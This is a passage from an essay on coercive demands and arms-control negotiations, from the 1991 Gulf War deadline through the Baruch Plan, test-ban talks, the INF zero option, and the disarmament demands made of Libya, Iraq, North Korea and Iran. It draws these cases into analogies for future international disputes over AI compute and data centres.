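Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces the following January. By 21 February 1991, the coalition was almost ready to attack on the ground, and Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal first. The next day, the coalition published its own terms, which the Los Angeles Times' *Comparing Terms for an Iraqi Pullout* printed beside the plan that Gorbachev had agreed with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz. The main differences were:

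| | Coalition | Soviet–Iraqi plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal begins | By noon in New York on 23 February | The day after a ceasefire |
| Iraqi troops leave Kuwait City | Within 2 days | Within 4 days |
| Iraqi troops leave Kuwait | Within 7 days | Within 21 days |
| Sanctions and reparations | The United Nations deals with them separately | The resolutions behind them lapse after the withdrawal |

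The dispute was therefore about more than the timetable. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater objected that if the sanctions ended, Saddam Hussein could use Iraq's oil money to rearm. He defended the seven-day limit by noting that Iraq had occupied Kuwait within hours. He also promised that coalition forces would not attack Iraqi troops who withdrew on these terms.

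Aziz told Gorbachev that withdrawing in a week was "quite impossible" because Iraq had 500,000 soldiers in Kuwait, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Tariq Aziz* (1991). He called even ten days unrealistic. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, couldn't see why an army that had taken the country in about a day needed 21 days to leave.

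They may have meant different kinds of withdrawal. Trager argues that Iraqi forces could not have left with their equipment in the shorter time, and that weakening the Iraqi army had by then become an important American goal. Events fit this explanation. Two days into the ground war, Saddam announced that his troops would complete their withdrawal that day, and the retreating army abandoned large numbers of tanks and vehicles.

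The deadline was therefore part of the coalition's demand. Iraq would have given up its conquest by leaving Kuwait in 21 days, but leaving in seven would also have meant losing much of its army. A deadline could similarly change how much a rival would have to give up under an AI demand. Suppose a government told a rival to shut down a group of large data centres. With six months, the rival could first move hospitals' and banks' software to other computers, but with only a week it might have to cut off the hospitals and banks.

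On Trager's account, Iraq should have concluded from the American insistence on a seven-day withdrawal that the threat was serious, because Washington was turning down a slower withdrawal that Iraq was much more likely to accept. Iraq also couldn't safely start to leave at its own pace, because its troops would have been easier to attack outside their prepared defences.

Saddam doesn't seem to have drawn such a clear conclusion. *Saddam wanted Soviets to head off U.S. in 1991* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2011) describes three transcripts of his meetings on 24 February 1991, the day the ground war began, from recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. The night before, he had written to Gorbachev that his nation and army were confused about whether the Soviet proposal or the American threats mattered more. With the attack under way, he still predicted that the United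 States would falter even if it lost only one soldier for every four Iraqis.

Trager may still be right about part of the signal. The short deadline could have convinced Saddam that Washington would start a ground war without convincing him that it would accept the casualties needed to finish one. Gorbachev's efforts probably made the message even less clear, since they gave Saddam hope that Moscow could get him better terms. In an AI dispute, a third government's offer to mediate might likewise lead the target to believe the original demand was still negotiable.

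The short deadline could also have suggested that complying was pointless. Gorbachev told the Indian politician Rajiv Gandhi that nobody would insist on seven days unless they wanted to avoid a political settlement. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev (1991) wrote in his diary that Bush didn't want Saddam to withdraw. Chernyaev was bitter about the failure of Soviet mediation, so he isn't a neutral witness. But in their 1998 memoir, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, acknowledged that they had worried about an Iraqi withdrawal that left Saddam's army intact.

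### Why 1962 ended differently

The content of the demand explains the peaceful outcome in 1962 better than the promise or the private talks that accompanied it. Moscow also offered Finland land and held private talks with it in 1939, and the coalition offered Iraqi troops a safe retreat, but neither offer led to a peaceful outcome. Khrushchev had to give up weapons that had been in Cuba for only a few weeks, and the demand didn't affect the Soviet Union's own territory, army or police. He would have been about as able to resist a later American demand as he had been before the crisis. Finland and Iraq would both have been weaker after complying, and Serbia would have had foreign officials helping to police its politics.

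In an AI dispute, the closest parallel to Cuba might be a demand that a rival remove its military AI systems from a base in a third country. A demand that it halt all large training runs at home would be more like asking Finland to give up border territory, because complying could leave the rival less able to refuse the next demand.

The 1962 crisis was the only one of the four in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear war may explain the outcome better than the terms do. But the failed Soviet threats over West Berlin show that fear alone doesn't make a target comply. The nuclear danger may instead have affected the terms Kennedy was willing to offer. Austria-Hungary had little to fear from Serbia itself, and Stalin had little to fear from Finland, so they had less reason to make their demands acceptable.

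This is somewhat encouraging for disputes over AI between nuclear powers, because both governments would have the same reason for caution. But in 1962, Kennedy could get the missiles out of Cuba and tolerate the rest of the Soviet arsenal. A government that expected a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless might think compromise was more dangerous than war.

The balance of forces doesn't explain the difference well. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962 and much stronger forces around Cuba. But in each of the other three crises, the demanding state was also far stronger than its target, which still refused at least some of the terms. If anything, the Soviet Union was the target best able to fight back. This fits Sechser's argument that states demand less from rivals that can hurt them, although a single case can't confirm it.

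The most serious alternative explanation is that the demands were insincere. If the demanding government had already decided on war, softer wording would probably not have kept the peace. This explanation fits 1914 well. It may partly explain 1991, although the coalition had publicly promised not to attack if Iraq complied, and breaking that promise would have been awkward. It fits 1939 less well, because Stalin bargained for a month and reduced some of his demands.

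The target of a demand can try to test whether the demand is sincere by accepting part of it and seeing whether the other side keeps talking. Kennedy passed this test when he built a settlement around Khrushchev's first offer, while the Austrian minister failed it by leaving Belgrade within hours. But the target also has to convince the other side that its own response is sincere. When Gorbachev told the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, that Iraq had agreed to leave Kuwait, Mubarak replied that nobody believed the Iraqi leaders and that they were only playing for time.

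## Arms control proposals between nuclear powers

For four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union asked each other to give up weapons that neither could take by force without a catastrophic war. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, but even then it proposed a treaty and didn't threaten to attack if Moscow refused. These negotiations are a better guide than the four ultimatums to what happens when one side makes a large demand that the other can simply refuse.

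### The Baruch Plan and who would go first

In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy, which committed him only to talks. The American plan that followed would have required much more. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the plan to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department.

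Oppenheimer's group thought inspectors alone couldn't stop a state from secretly making bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread these plants among several countries. If the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would be far ahead, so each state would have some assurance that didn't depend on the others' promises.

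President Truman had appointed the financier Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the commission largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch toughened the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946, in a speech that offered a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet raw materials and end with the United States giving up its weapons.

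Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days later:

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening step | A survey of Soviet raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons, and their destruction within three months |
| Who gives up most at the start | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| Dangerous atomic work | An international authority runs it | States run it, and a UN committee checks that they keep the agreement |
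| Punishment | Swift, with no veto | Under each state's own laws, with the veto intact |

Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were Washington's ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium supplies. Baruch wanted Moscow to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that nobody else was building any.

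The two delegations also spent months arguing about the veto, although Wallace and other critics thought it hardly mattered. If a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to drop the demand. A public commitment can help a negotiator hold out for something valuable, but Baruch had committed himself to a demand worth very little.

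In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better plan than Baruch's would have succeeded. Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors themselves as a danger. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected to be the only ones who had it for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, described Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation" in 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and both kept working on their weapons throughout the talks. Baruch's terms therefore probably had more effect on how the talks failed than on whether they failed.

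Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for powerful technologies such as AI. One is that a radical proposal can become official policy if the technology is spectacular enough and international politics is already in upheaval. But its supporters may have different motives, some of them cynical, so support can disappear quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that any agreement carried out in stages will favour one side at some stage, and that the two sides may disagree about how much.

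This last problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare all their large data centres this year, and the United States agreed to relax its controls on chip exports next year. If the agreement collapsed between the two steps, the United States would know where China's large data centres were, and China would still be short of chips. Relaxing some of the controls with each round of declarations would leave China less exposed.

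The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale. The comparison has limits, several of which Zaidi and Dafoe list themselves. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI would also be even harder to give up than nuclear weapons were, because there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, while extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can survive an attack and strike back.

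### Twenty inspections or three

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a permanent ban. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests. A delayed halt gives each side a reason to finish its work first, so a pause in AI training announced months ahead might set off a similar rush.

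The moratorium lasted until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, but the permanent ban was stuck on inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, whereas a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and Moscow called this an excuse for spying. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Arms Control Association and a letter from President Kennedy to Khrushchev record most of the bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year:

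| Date | American position | Soviet position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

A newspaper report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a further Western offer, believed to be for 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw his own offer.

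Some of the trouble came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Khrushchev thought Washington had raised its terms after he accepted them, while Kennedy thought he had made a large concession and got nothing in return.

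By March 1963, the gap between the American and Soviet positions on test ban inspections had shrunk from seventeen inspections to four. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article that month in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that a difference this small couldn't matter to either country, so a continued deadlock would mean that they weren't negotiating sincerely. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, was less sure. He wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that Khrushchev might not want a treaty, that he might be driving a hard bargain, or that Soviet politics might prevent him from going above three. Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would accept even five or six.

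If three inspections was Khrushchev's limit, the United States gained nothing by lowering its demand from 20 to seven. Similarly, in Sechser's model, a softer demand reduces the risk of refusal only if it falls below the most the target can accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials also disagreed about the minimum number of inspections they needed.

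The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, an alternative the Western powers had long favoured, according to interviews with diplomats compiled by ADST (2016), an American oral history association. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil. Negotiators in Moscow then took only 12 days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

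A narrower demand wasn't enough by itself, though. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had offered much the same partial ban, alongside a complete one with inspections, and the Soviet Union had rejected both. The Cuban missile crisis then made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reduce tension. The earlier offer gave them a draft they could agree on quickly once they wanted a treaty.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but did much less to slow the arms race. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests underground after 1963. France and China didn't sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, regretted the lost chance to hold back new kinds of warhead. The partial ban may have made a complete one less likely, because it dealt with fallout,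 which worried voters most.

AI negotiators could face a similar choice. A ban on publishing models that can help people make biological weapons would need few inspectors, since anyone could see a breach. But companies and armies could keep training such models in private, as the nuclear powers kept testing underground.

### The zero option, which Moscow was supposed to refuse

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond with new American missiles. Brookings (2016) describes the American missiles as either leverage for a deal or, if talks failed, a way to fill a perceived gap in NATO's options for escalation. In November 1981, President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped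 all its intermediate-range ones.

Under the proposal, Moscow would have given up missiles it already had in return for NATO cancelling missiles it didn't plan to deploy for another two years. A diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalls that people thought the proposal ridiculous and saw it as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Its main champion was Richard Perle, a Pentagon official whom TIME described as a vigorous opponent of earlier arms control. History News Network quotes Thomas Graham, of the American arms control agency, who later called it "a formula for stalemate", adopted so that the talks would fail and NATO could deploy its missiles. It also quotes Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, who said that some of the proposal's designers expected Moscow to refuse it.

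Reagan's zero option also had sincere supporters. The West German government had lobbied for a zero option before he adopted it, and urged the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to take it seriously. Soviet officials therefore had good evidence for seeing the proposal as sincere as well as for seeing it as a trick.

Moscow rejected the zero option, and several smaller deals also failed. In the summer of 1982, the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva that would have left each side 75 missile launchers in Europe. Both governments turned it down. The following March, Reagan offered an interim agreement with equal numbers above zero, which Moscow also refused. TIME's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that in October, Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at western Europe from 243 to about 140 if NATO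 cancelled its missile deployment altogether, so only NATO would have gone to zero.

The West German parliament voted for the new missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Moscow also moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The talks didn't resume until 12 March 1985, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987), a paper by ACDA, the American arms control agency.

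Mikhail Gorbachev revived the zero option at a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986 and wanted it to cover shorter-range missiles as well. *Milestones*, a State Department history, says the Reagan administration was more inclined to consider the idea because it had originally proposed it. Gorbachev at first made the deal conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme, but dropped this condition in early 1987. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, eliminated the whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

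There are two main explanations for why Moscow changed its mind. One is that firmness worked. Kieninger writes that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed the Soviet Union wouldn't reduce its SS-20s until NATO had deployed its own missiles. Shultz wanted to combine deployment with a serious attempt to improve relations. The other is that the Soviet Union changed. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe a process of learning about nuclear war and building trust, with a stalemate that lasted until Gorbachev came to power.

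The timing gives some support to both explanations. Moscow agreed to resume the talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, so the deployment may well have persuaded the old leadership that staying away was pointless. But that leadership had faced the American missiles for more than a year without accepting the zero option. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without asking for equal cuts in return, which suggests that he would have reduced his arsenal under less pressure too.

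Deployment also changed what the Soviet Union stood to gain from the zero option. In 1981, Soviet leaders could hope that protests in western Europe would stop the American missiles without any Soviet concession. By 1986 the missiles were in place, and some could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The demand was almost the same, but accepting it would now remove those missiles. Firmness probably made the zero option a better bargain for the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to accept it.

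A government could try to repeat this with AI by building data centres that it would later offer to give up, but this seems less promising than it was with missiles. Unlike a missile in storage, a data centre earns money and trains the next model in peacetime, so its owner might not want to part with it. A rival government would also have good reason to see the construction as an attempt to win the race.

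### Asking China to accept limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In his first term, President Trump sought a broader treaty that would include China and limit all Russian warheads, but he achieved neither, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?* Under President Biden, the two countries extended New START for five years in 2021. It expired in February 2026.

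Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and his officials said they wanted talks that included China. In AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks needed* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio says China's stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and could pass 1,000 by 2030. The same week, another American official accused China of secret nuclear tests, which Beijing denied.

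China said it would not join nuclear talks "at this stage", as AFP's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026) reports. It argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those two countries should make large cuts first.

"The same limits for everyone" could mean several things, which is part of the problem. The table applies three possible rules to approximate stockpiles for November 2026, taken from *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an article on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny.

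| Rule | United States (3,700 warheads) | Russia (4,400) | China (600) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody adds any | Keeps 3,700 | Keeps 4,400 | Keeps 600 |
| Everyone cuts a third | Keeps about 2,470 | Keeps about 2,930 | Keeps 400 |
| Nobody may have more than 1,000 | Scraps 2,700 | Scraps 3,400 | May add 400 |

All three rules are reciprocal, but the first two would keep China at about a sixth of the American warhead total. The third would let China build more warheads while the other countries scrapped most of theirs. Negotiators of a treaty on computing power for AI would face the same choice, and the country with fewer chips would probably prefer a common ceiling to a freeze.

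Portal Obronny also describes a deeper objection, based on China's need for secrecy. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces have to survive an attack, and a small arsenal survives partly because an enemy doesn't know where all of it is. If this is China's main reason for refusing, a more generous offer on numbers might not persuade it.

Smaller requests have been slightly more successful. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and China held arms control consultations in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. China has refused to commit to new agreements to give notice of missile launches, but it voluntarily warned the United States before testing long-range missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. After New START expired, the Arms Control Association's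 *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* urged Washington to propose talks with Beijing alone, arguing that the format mattered.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). China has therefore agreed to discuss risk without accepting any limits. The dialogue may achieve little, because the five permanent members of the Security Council have held a similar one since 2010 with no measurable results for arms control.

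The United States may have lost an agreement with Russia by insisting that China take part. For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Washington might have let New START's limits lapse anyway, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and it had other complaints about the treaty.

A much smaller demand might suit all three. The European Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, the figure in New START. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has. The limit would change little at first and could become unstable without verification. But it would get Beijing to accept a numerical limit for the first time.

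### When asking for everything paid off

The zero option is the only one of these maximal proposals that became a treaty on roughly its original terms, and it took six years and a new Soviet leader. The expectation that the Soviets would refuse also helped. Officials who expect a refusal have little reason to make a proposal complicated, and Reagan had praised this simple one so publicly that he could hardly reject it when Gorbachev said yes. An insincere demand can commit the government that makes it, although nobody could have planned on that in 1981.

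Holding out for a full agreement does the most harm when it means giving up a smaller one that the other side would accept. The United States and Britain avoided this in the test ban talks by offering a partial treaty alongside the complete one. The delay still did harm, because the nuclear powers kept testing in the atmosphere in the meantime. Trump gave up a smaller agreement in 2026 when he turned down another year of limits on Russia. Baruch had no smaller agreement to fall back on, but it isn't clear that Stalin would have accepted one.

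None of these demands led to war. The worst results were broken-off talks, hurried tests and extra missiles, which are dangerous but much less serious than the wars that followed the notes to Serbia and Finland. The demands were no smaller, so the most likely reason for the difference is that nobody threatened to attack a country for refusing. Baruch, for example, proposed punishing states that broke the treaty, not states that declined to sign it.

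A state that makes a sweeping AI demand without a threat of force could therefore probably try again later if refused, but the demand may no longer make sense by then. The SS-20 missile posed the same problem in 1987 as in 1981, whereas a limit on computing power proposed in 2027 might be useless by 2033, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

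## Demands that a weaker state give up its weapons programme

The Soviet Union could turn down the Baruch Plan without much fear of attack. A weaker state that refuses to give up a weapons programme may face sanctions or bombing, but it may also fear the same treatment if it agrees. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme by threatening sanctions or force, 15 of which won some concession. Threats in general succeed less often, but he counts any change in the target's behaviour as a concession, and at least four of the 15 concessions lasted less than ten years. In the cases he studied closely, the obstacle was more often that the target doubted it would be spared if it agreed than that it doubted the threat.

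### Why a stronger threat can fail

The steps a state takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A simple calculation, which is not Pauly's, shows how this could affect whether a target complies. Suppose an attack would do the target 100 units of harm and the concession would do it 55. The target should comply only if complying reduces the expected harm from an attack by more than 55 units.

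| | Chance of attack if it refuses | Chance of attack if it complies | Expected harm it avoids by complying | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a military build-up | 70% | 10% | 60 | Complies |
| After the build-up | 90% | 40% | 50 | Refuses |
| After the build-up, with a better promise | 90% | 10% | 80 | Complies |

The build-up makes the threat more believable but weakens the promise by more, so a target that would have complied now refuses. The coercer could regain compliance by restoring the promise, or by reducing the demand until the target would lose only 45 by complying. The coercer therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether the demand was too large or the promise too weak.

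Haun favours the simpler explanation that demands fail because the target would lose too much by complying. On that view, a small enough demand should succeed. Pauly's argument implies that even a small demand will fail if the target expects the same punishment whether or not it complies.

Disarmament makes it harder to separate the two explanations, because a state that gives up its weapons also becomes easier to attack and so loses some of its protection against a broken promise.

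### Making the promise believable

A target may suspect that the coercer has already decided on war and is negotiating for show, or that it will take advantage of a weakened opponent. Even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that complied. Pauly describes three ways this could happen and a remedy for each:

| Why punishment may follow compliance | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Several demands share the same penalty | Give each demand a penalty that can end separately |
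| A legislature or an ally can punish the target on its own | Win over these potential spoilers, or keep them out of the talks |
| The concession reveals misconduct and leads to new demands | Show the target how much the coercer already knows |

In the 1980s, South Africa faced sanctions over both apartheid and its nuclear programme. Its leaders expected the sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they met the nuclear demands, so they saw little to gain from meeting them.

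Iraq's disclosures in 1995 show how a concession can backfire. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run secret weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that year, and Iraq hurriedly disclosed what he might reveal. The CIA later judged this a real attempt to be open about the programmes, but at the time the disclosures mostly convinced Western governments that Iraq was good at hiding things.

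Dropping a maximal aim such as regime change can also help. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), the conclusion to his book, Pauly attributes this to the smaller demand, not to a better promise. Both may matter in practice, because a government that stops calling for a rival's overthrow is asking for less and also giving the rival's leaders some reason to think they will survive if they comply.

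Haun is more optimistic, arguing that great powers have largely overcome doubts about their promises by forming coalitions, involving other great powers in negotiations, and exchanging concessions in small steps. Pauly thinks the effect of a coalition depends on what its other members want. Members that would settle for less than the coercer make its promise more reassuring, because they will probably keep to the deal even if the coercer doesn't, but members that want more may punish the target even if it complies.

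### Libya before and after 2003

In 2003, the United States and Britain wanted Muammar Gaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors confirm that he had done so. In return, they offered a way out of sanctions and tried to convince him that they would not invade Libya as they had invaded Iraq. He agreed in December, six days after American forces captured Saddam Hussein.

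The timing makes it look as though the threat worked. But Pauly finds that Gaddafi responded to the invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture by asking for assurances, because he suspected that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and then attack anyway. They used all three of Pauly's remedies:

- From 1998, United Nations sanctions dealt with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and American sanctions dealt with weapons. Libya could therefore settle one dispute at a time.
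- The talks in 2003 were secret, which kept out hawkish American advisers and Israeli leaders.
- American and British spies showed the Libyans what they had learned about the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. Admitting to the purchases would then reveal little.

The best opposing explanation is that Libya gave up very little. Its nuclear programme had struggled for years, so Gaddafi was trading a distant prospect of a bomb for relief from sanctions, while a large American army was in the region. This could easily explain why he wanted a deal, but it explains less well why Libya tended to confess only to what the other side already knew. Pauly accepts that the invasion of Iraq prompted Gaddafi to explore a deal, and that a lack of assurances doesn't fully explain Libya's defiance before 1998. The small demand probably made an agreement possible, and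 the assurances helped the two sides conclude it.

In 2011, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, which Pauly counts as a broken promise. The two governments were responding to his violent repression of an uprising, not to anything he had done with his weapons programme, but this distinction would hardly reassure another ruler considering disarmament. North Korean state media later said the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up by force.

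However, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death. His fall seems to have made American promises harder to believe without making them worthless.

### Iraq and the 48-hour demand

Iraq destroyed its stocks of banned weapons in the early 1990s, while hiding much of what it had done before then, and by 2002 it had few banned weapons left to give up. But the sanctions remained after the stocks were destroyed. In 1997, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea of ending them if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 he stopped cooperating, although he expected to be bombed for it, and American and British air strikes followed that December.

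Iraq's case is Pauly's strongest evidence that a missing assurance can matter by itself. Iraq was refusing inspections rather than the surrender of an arsenal, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he believed the threat. However, the demand may have seemed larger to him than its terms suggested, because Albright had also called for a change of government in Baghdad.

The events of 2002 are harder for Pauly to explain. In November, the Security Council adopted a resolution demanding new inspections, and Saddam let the inspectors in, even though he had at least as much reason as in 1998 to expect punishment whatever he did. Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails this test. Perhaps Saddam thought there was still a small chance of avoiding an invasion, which would be far worse than air strikes. He also had little to give up, since the inspectors found few prohibited weapons beyond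 missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres.

In March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. The demand was maximal, and it came without a believable promise, because Bush had said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Both explanations predict that Saddam would refuse, so we can't use the ultimatum to choose between them.

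The build-up of American troops illustrates the assurance dilemma better. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, hoped that it would persuade Iraq to comply. But the Pentagon warned that the troops couldn't stay at high readiness through the summer heat, which gave Washington a reason to attack in the spring. The deployment therefore made the threat believable but also made it harder for Washington not to attack. In February, an Iraqi official told the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, that nothing either of them did would stop the war.

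Haun argues that the American demand was a pretext for war, as Austria's note to Serbia had been. Saddam undermined the pretext by accepting the Security Council's resolution, but Bush invaded anyway. Bush had told an interviewer in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam "needs to go". If Haun is right, neither a smaller demand nor a better promise would have prevented the war.

The historian Melvyn Leffler found that the Bush administration had never settled whether disarmament or regime change came first. This makes it hard to tell whether the demand that Iraq disarm was sincere, and Iraqi officials had even less evidence to judge by at the time.

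### North Korea and irreversible disarmament

For much of this century, the United States has asked North Korea for "complete, verifiable, irreversible" dismantlement of its nuclear programme. By the end of 2017, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and tested missiles that could reach the continental United States, so complete dismantlement would mean giving up a working arsenal. Libya gave up much less, because its nuclear programme had not yet produced a weapon.

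The demand that North Korea's disarmament be "irreversible" creates a problem of assurance, because the sanctions relief it would receive in return can be reversed. A US president can restore sanctions by signing an order, as President Trump did against Iran in 2018, but North Korea would need years to rebuild if it had handed over its warheads and dismantled its reactors.

Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, met in Hanoi in February 2019. According to North Korea's foreign minister, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear complex, if the United Nations lifted the main sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump said that Kim wanted nearly all the sanctions lifted and that Yongbyon was not enough. The two leaders left without an agreement.

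Taken at face value, the talks failed because each leader wanted more than the other would give, which could have happened even if they trusted each other. But distrust may have affected what Kim demanded. If he expected Washington to delay or cancel later relief, it made sense to ask for most of it at the start.

He had reason to expect that. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* points out that Washington could replace nuclear sanctions with sanctions over missiles or human rights, and that Congress was unlikely to approve much relief under any president. In May 2018, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, also recommended the "Libya model" on television. Bolton presumably meant Libya's disarmament in 2003, but North Korean officials responded by talking about Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011.

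The best argument against Pauly is that Kim would have kept his arsenal whatever Washington promised, because no promise protects a government as well as nuclear weapons do. Pauly's own advice partly supports this view, since he suggests that the United States ask for less by setting denuclearisation aside for now and seeking arms control and risk reduction. North Korea did make nuclear concessions between 1994 and 2003, before it had tested a weapon, but by 2019 it had much more to lose, so the size of the demand was probably the larger obstacle.

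### Iran and zero enrichment

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need about 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich to 3.67% under close inspection, and in return the Obama administration and its partners lifted nuclear-related sanctions. The administration had kept its nuclear demands separate from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Pauly also notes that Iran began negotiating only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which is hard to explain if only threats matter.

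Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In March 2025, he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and reportedly set a two-month deadline for a new deal. *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm* (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026) describes five rounds of talks through Omani mediators. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before a sixth round was due, and American forces later bombed three nuclear sites.

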